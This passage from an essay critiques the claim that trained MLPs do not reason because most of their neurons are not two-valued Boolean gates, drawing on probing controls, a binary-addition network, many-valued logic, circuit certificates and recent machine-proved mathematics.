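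A control task, a method from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), can detect this. We fit the same kind of readout to random labels, which the network is unlikely to represent. If the readout does as well on those as on the gate, it is computing the gate itself rather than reading it from the neurons. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), readouts for parity were at least 99.97% accurate on the real labels and stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50% on shuffled ones.

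Control tasks don't tell us whether training created the gate, however. For that, we need to fit readouts to an untrained layer of the same width. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no biases already makes every pairwise AND available on sparse inputs. Four neurons are enough to illustrate the idea:

½ [ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)]

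This equals AND on all four rows of the truth table. The readout adds neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. In a wide random layer, each pair of inputs has many neurons of both kinds, and averaging over them reduces the interference from other inputs. Newgas found a similar pattern of readouts after freezing the first layer at random values. Training the first layer reduced the error only by a constant factor.

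Untrained layers often do well outside Boolean tasks too. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), random features from an untrained image network cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a readout of molecules' drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, suggest a further check, which is to predict a layer's outputs from the hidden variables. In their simulation, two hidden variables could be predicted from the outputs about equally well in random and trained networks once the layer had around 100 neurons. In the other direction, at a width of 1,024, the variables explained 99% of the variance in the outputs of a network trained with weight decay, but only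 about 20% in a random one. The equivalent for gates is to measure how much of the layer's activity the candidate gates explain. A low score wouldn't show that a gate is unused, because a network can rely on a signal that makes up a small part of a layer's activity.

The network may use a gate even if the trained layer only ties with the untrained one, since later layers may have learned to read a gate that was available from the start. To test whether the network uses the gate, we have to intervene on the gate's value, which is harder when the gate is spread over several neurons. In the layer of b and c, the smallest change that raises the XOR readout 3c − 4b from 0 to 1 adds 0.12 to c and subtracts 0.16 from b. At (0,0), this would set b to −0.16, which no ReLU neuron can output, so we might learn little about the network's normal behaviour from its response.

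Swapping in both neurons' outputs from another input (an interchange intervention) avoids impossible values, but it can change several gates at once. Replacing the outputs for (0,0) with those for (1,0) turns on both XOR and OR, so we couldn't tell from a change in the network's answer which of them it uses. Replacing the outputs for (1,0) with those for (1,1) turns XOR off and AND on but leaves OR unchanged. If the answer changes after the first swap but not after the second, the network is probably using OR.

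Removing a gate's readout direction is less conclusive, because the layer may hold a second copy of the gate. Before concluding that the network doesn't need the gate, we should fit a new readout to the remaining activations and check that it can no longer recover AND.

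## What a low count implies about logical reasoning

Li and colleagues counted two-valued neurons because they wanted to know whether trained networks reason. They report that roughly 80% of the neurons in their MLPs compute no Boolean gate, and say this casts doubt on the networks' "reasoning abilities". The full argument has four steps.

1. To reason through a Boolean task is to compute a Boolean function with a Boolean circuit.
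2. A network does this only if its neurons act as gates.
3. Most neurons in the trained MLPs take more than two values, so they aren't gates.
4. There is therefore reason to doubt that the MLPs reason.

The paper gives the definition in step 1, measures the rate in step 3 and draws the conclusion in step 4. It never states step 2, but without that step the count has no bearing on reasoning. Two of its four authors had come close to stating step 2 six months earlier. In *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart write that a network can efficiently approximate a function only if it can emulate each step of an algorithm that computes the function. They present this as their understanding and don't prove it.

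### Right answers and how a network gets them

Computing a function with a circuit involves an outcome, which is a truth table with every row right, and a procedure, which is the particular series of gates that produces it. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart's definitions separate the two, since a circuit is a graph with a gate at each node and several circuits can compute the same function. The MLPs solved about 99% of the tasks or more, so any doubt about their logical reasoning has to be about the procedure.

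One could reasonably worry that the MLPs memorized their tables. Li and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks often memorize their examples, and they tested their own MLPs on the training rows, so memorizing each table would have been enough for a perfect score.

The two-value test can't detect memorization. Suppose the task is to tell whether at least 11 of 20 inputs are on. A network can memorize the truth table by using one hidden neuron for each of the 431,910 true rows. Each hidden neuron computes an AND of all 20 inputs, negating those that are off in its row, and the output neuron adds up the results. Every neuron takes only two values, so this lookup table gets a perfect score.

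Another network counts the inputs that are on. If s is that count, the network computes ReLU(s − 10) − ReLU(s − 11), which is 1 when s is at least 11 and 0 otherwise. Its two hidden neurons take eleven and ten different values, so its hidden layer scores zero. Yet of the two networks, only this one applies a single rule to every input. If reasoning is supposed to be the opposite of memorizing, the test ranks them in the wrong order.

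Lookup tables like this one appear in proofs of what networks can represent. To prove that their own model can represent any Boolean function, Li and colleagues write the function as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each true row, and arrange the gates in a tree. The circuit their theorem guarantees is a lookup table made of gates. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart prove a similar theorem for ReLU networks, covering every function whose inputs and outputs have finite precision. Their network produces a spike at each possible input and scales it to the correct output. They call the number of parameters this can take "wildly infeasible".

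The definition in step 1 is also very lenient toward systems made of gates, because "reasoning" here refers to a type of machine, regardless of how well it performs its task. Even a stochastic Boolean circuit with random weights reasons in this sense, though it probably doesn't compute anything useful.

### Does every neuron have to be a gate?

The main result of Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart is the best evidence against step 2. They start from a circuit and replace each gate with a small ReLU network that computes the same function, which they call surgery. The resulting network has roughly the same shape as the circuit and about as many neurons as the circuit has gates. They list the size of the replacement for each kind of gate. For two strings of B bits, for example, AND takes one layer of B neurons, while XOR takes two layers of width up to 2B.

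This result shows that ReLU networks can reason in exactly the sense of step 1, at least when a person chooses the weights. But not every neuron in such a network has to be a gate. The paper's XOR network, for example, includes a counting neuron.

A network built entirely from the two-neuron OR modules of Ghoukasian and Kratsios, each with three inputs of its own, would have no two-valued hidden neurons, yet it would still follow its circuit diagram exactly, with a pair of neurons for each gate. Step 2 is therefore false as a general rule. A weaker version, that some identifiable part of the network must act as each gate, is consistent with these examples, but counting single neurons doesn't test it. Training may also spread a gate over many neurons.

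A graded value can also become a truth value later. Neither neuron in the counting network is two-valued, but their difference is always 0 or 1. Li and colleagues similarly threshold an MLP's graded output to get its answer. Applying a threshold after a hidden neuron seems just as acceptable as applying one after the last neuron.

A more radical objection is that any network running on a digital computer is already a Boolean circuit, because the hardware stores each number as bits and uses logic gates to add and multiply. For example, the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2) outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 over its truth table and fails the test. But as two-bit numbers, these outputs are 00, 01, 01 and 10, so the left bit computes AND and the right bit computes XOR.

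Taken literally, step 1 makes every network on every computer a Boolean reasoner, even one with random weights, so it is too weak a test of whether an MLP reasons logically. The circuit of bits is also too large to be useful to a reader. An MLP with four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, each multiplication combines two 24-bit numbers, which takes 576 ANDs by long multiplication. The whole network therefore needs more than 190,000 ANDs, not counting any additions.

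So Li and colleagues have a good reason to look for gates at a level where a person might be able to read them. Neurons are a natural choice, but one could also look lower, at bits, or higher, at groups of neurons. The paper doesn't rule out reasoning in a network whose gates are at another level.

### A network that adds without gates

A trained network can do binary addition without using gates. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a small network that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs the eight bits of their sum, dropping any final carry. The network is about the size of the smallest MLPs of Li and colleagues, with three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons and 422 parameters in total.

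The author expected the network to rediscover the adder circuit from electronics textbooks, with neurons as its logic gates, because earlier networks had done something similar on other problems. The textbook circuit uses up to five gates for each bit and passes a carry from each bit to the next. For 8-bit numbers, the author thought the circuit could need at least eight layers.

The trained network adds the two numbers without using carries. In the first layer, a typical neuron's weights double from one bit to the next and are roughly the same for both numbers. The weighted sum therefore converts each number's bits into a single quantity and adds the two quantities in one step, much as a digital-to-analog converter turns bits into a voltage.

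The network then has to convert the total back into bits. As the total counts up from zero, its lowest bit goes 0, 1, 0, 1, the next goes 0, 0, 1, 1, and each further bit alternates half as often as the one before. Every output bit is therefore a square wave in the total. The author designed the first layer's activation function for logic tasks, and it is shaped like a single flattened wave. The first-layer neurons use it to produce smooth waves with periods such as 4, 8 and 32. The later layers combine these waves and flatten their peaks, which pushes the outputs toward −1 (false) and 1 (true).

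The write-up doesn't count the distinct values each neuron takes, but a neuron whose output follows a smooth wave over dozens of totals takes far more than two. The network is also much too small to be a lookup table. Its full truth table has 65,536 rows of eight output bits, or 524,288 bits, while its 422 parameters hold 13,504 bits at 32 bits each. The author reports perfect accuracy on 32,385 input combinations. These cover about half of the rows, or nearly all of them if swapping the two numbers never changes the answer.

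This is a single informal write-up, and some details limit how far its findings carry over to ReLU networks. The activation function is already wave-shaped, although the author got much the same solution with a sine function. During training, the author also repeatedly rounded weights that were close to simple values, to make the pattern easier to see. The author inferred the mechanism by reading weights and plotting outputs, and did not test it by changing a neuron's value.

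Even so, the addition network is a good counterexample to the idea that a network without Boolean gates must only appear to reason. Its inputs and correct outputs are strings of bits, so the task is Boolean, but the network solves it with arithmetic. For a network with three layers, this is arguably a better method than the textbook circuit. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart would presumably accept it as another type of reasoning, because in their paper the gates determine the type of reasoning and can be arithmetic as well as Boolean.

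### Truth values between true and false

Li and colleagues justify their two-value limit by arguing that otherwise "there have to be more than two truth values which is impossible". That holds in classical logic, but the logician Jan Łukasiewicz published a logic with three truth values in 1920 and later extended it to every number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In his system, the AND of a and b can be defined as max(0, a + b − 1) and their OR as min(a + b, 1).

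| a | b | a AND b | a OR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

This AND is exactly the ReLU neuron ReLU(a + b − 1). The OR is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), so it takes one neuron plus a subtraction that the next layer can do. A neuron with many output values may therefore still perform a logical operation on partly true statements.

The reply is weaker when a network's inputs are binary, as they were in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The formulas for AND, OR and negation (1 − a) all turn 0s and 1s into 0s and 1s, so if every neuron computed one of these operations, every neuron would pass the two-value test. The graded neurons in the MLPs fail that test, so they must be computing something else.

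We can get graded values by adding constants to the logic, such as a statement that is always true to degree 0.7. The formula (x1 AND 0.7) OR (x2 AND 0.2) equals 0.7·x1 + 0.2·x2 on binary inputs, and takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. A ReLU neuron with weights 0.7 and 0.2 has the same outputs, and we could read it as a graded OR that gives more weight to x1 than to x2.

But if we allow constants, a formula can reproduce any list of outputs between 0 and 1. For each row of the truth table, we AND together the inputs or their negations so that the result is 1 only on that row, then AND this with a constant equal to the desired output. We then join the results for all the rows with ORs. So every neuron, trained or random, computes a formula of many-valued logic once we scale its outputs to between 0 and 1. Many-valued logic therefore refutes the claim that logic can't have more than two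 truth values, but it doesn't show that any particular neuron is doing logic in an informative way. To show that, we would want a short formula that also predicts how the neuron's output changes when we change its inputs.

### What two-valued neurons are good for

The count is still useful. Li and colleagues most want a certificate, meaning a guarantee about how a system works that doesn't depend on trying it out, and two-valued neurons have a real advantage in providing one.

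If all 100 neurons in a network with 40 binary inputs were two-input gates, 400 rows would describe the network exactly, four for each gate. The network's full truth table would have about 1.1 trillion rows. An engineer could load the 400 rows into the software that chip designers use to compare circuits, or trace a wrong answer back to the gate that caused it. The stochastic Boolean circuit can be described this way whatever its weights, so retraining doesn't require a new check.

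Even if an MLP with graded neurons gets every row right, its correctness can't be broken down into facts about its parts. It is only known to be correct on the rows that someone has tried. The breakdown could use groups of neurons that compute gates instead of single neurons. Ghoukasian and Kratsios get their guarantees this way, but they know where the groups are because they compiled the network themselves. In a trained network someone has to find the groups, and a search may turn up many ways to label them as gates that fit equally well.

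A certificate needs nearly all the neurons to be two-valued, though. Finding that 20% of an MLP's neurons are two-valued doesn't give us 20% of a circuit diagram, because a gate's inputs must be two-valued too. In a network with two hidden layers of 16, each second-layer neuron reads all 16 neurons in the first layer, and at the measured rate only about two of those would be two-valued. Even if a second-layer neuron passed the test, most of its inputs would not be truth values. For the purpose of certifying a circuit, a rate of 20% is therefore about as bad as zero. The paper's concluding remark that low rates raise concerns about "circuit-level reasoning in classical architectures" is much easier to defend than a general doubt about reasoning.

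The certificate guarantees only that the system is a circuit, so someone still has to check that it's the right circuit. Li and colleagues open their paper by warning that contaminated training data or malicious prompts can wreck a model's reasoning. A stochastic Boolean circuit trained on a contaminated truth table would still be a valid circuit, and it might compute the contaminated table perfectly. A person could at least inspect its diagram, which could make the error easier to find.

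### From a thousand parameters to a language model

Li and colleagues present their work as a response to the rise of AI agents and reasoning language models. But their MLPs are tiny, and there is little reason to expect the count to mean the same thing in large language models.

A language model has no usable truth table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, the number of possible 1,000-token prompts is about 4,700 digits long. We could test a sample of prompts, but nearly every neuron that did anything would probably fail. Neurons in a language model receive real-valued inputs that differ from prompt to prompt. As in the first layer of an MLP, a ReLU neuron that is active on more than one prompt will nearly always take more than two values. Many language models also use smooth activation functions, which don't set negative sums to zero. Since nearly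 all these neurons would fail however well the model reasoned, the test can't provide evidence about its reasoning.

The doubt also rests on the claim that trained systems reason badly in practice. Li and colleagues support this claim with studies mostly from 2020 to 2025, which were fair descriptions of the models of their time. They include two 2021 benchmarks, one of mathematical word problems and one of more advanced mathematics, and a 2023 study in which language models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A".

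A low count of Boolean gates is a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 reason. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension. The models generated the final proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, followed the next day.

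Nobody had written such a proof before, so the models can't have memorized it. This is strong evidence against any general claim that trained networks only store and repeat their training examples. But it doesn't show how the models found the proof, just as a perfect truth table doesn't show whether an MLP looked up its answers or counted.

OpenAI had earlier made the reverse of Li and colleagues' inference in *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, which presents an AI solution to a well-known open problem as evidence of the depth of the model's reasoning. This is clearly right if reasoning means producing a long chain of valid steps toward a conclusion that nobody knew. But the result is no evidence either way if reasoning means that the model's neurons act as gates, because Lean checks the steps in the written proof, and many different internal procedures could produce the same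 proof.

Lean proofs are certificates too, but they certify a model's output, not the mechanism that produced it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports ten other results, each with a Lean certificate that the model wrote itself. Such a certificate can establish that an argument is correct without making it clearer. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of the company's papers introduces its crucial idea deep in the text without explanation, and says of the Lean proof, "that doesn't give me any understanding". A proof that can leave an expert without an understanding of the argument is unlikely to reveal how the neurons that produced it work.
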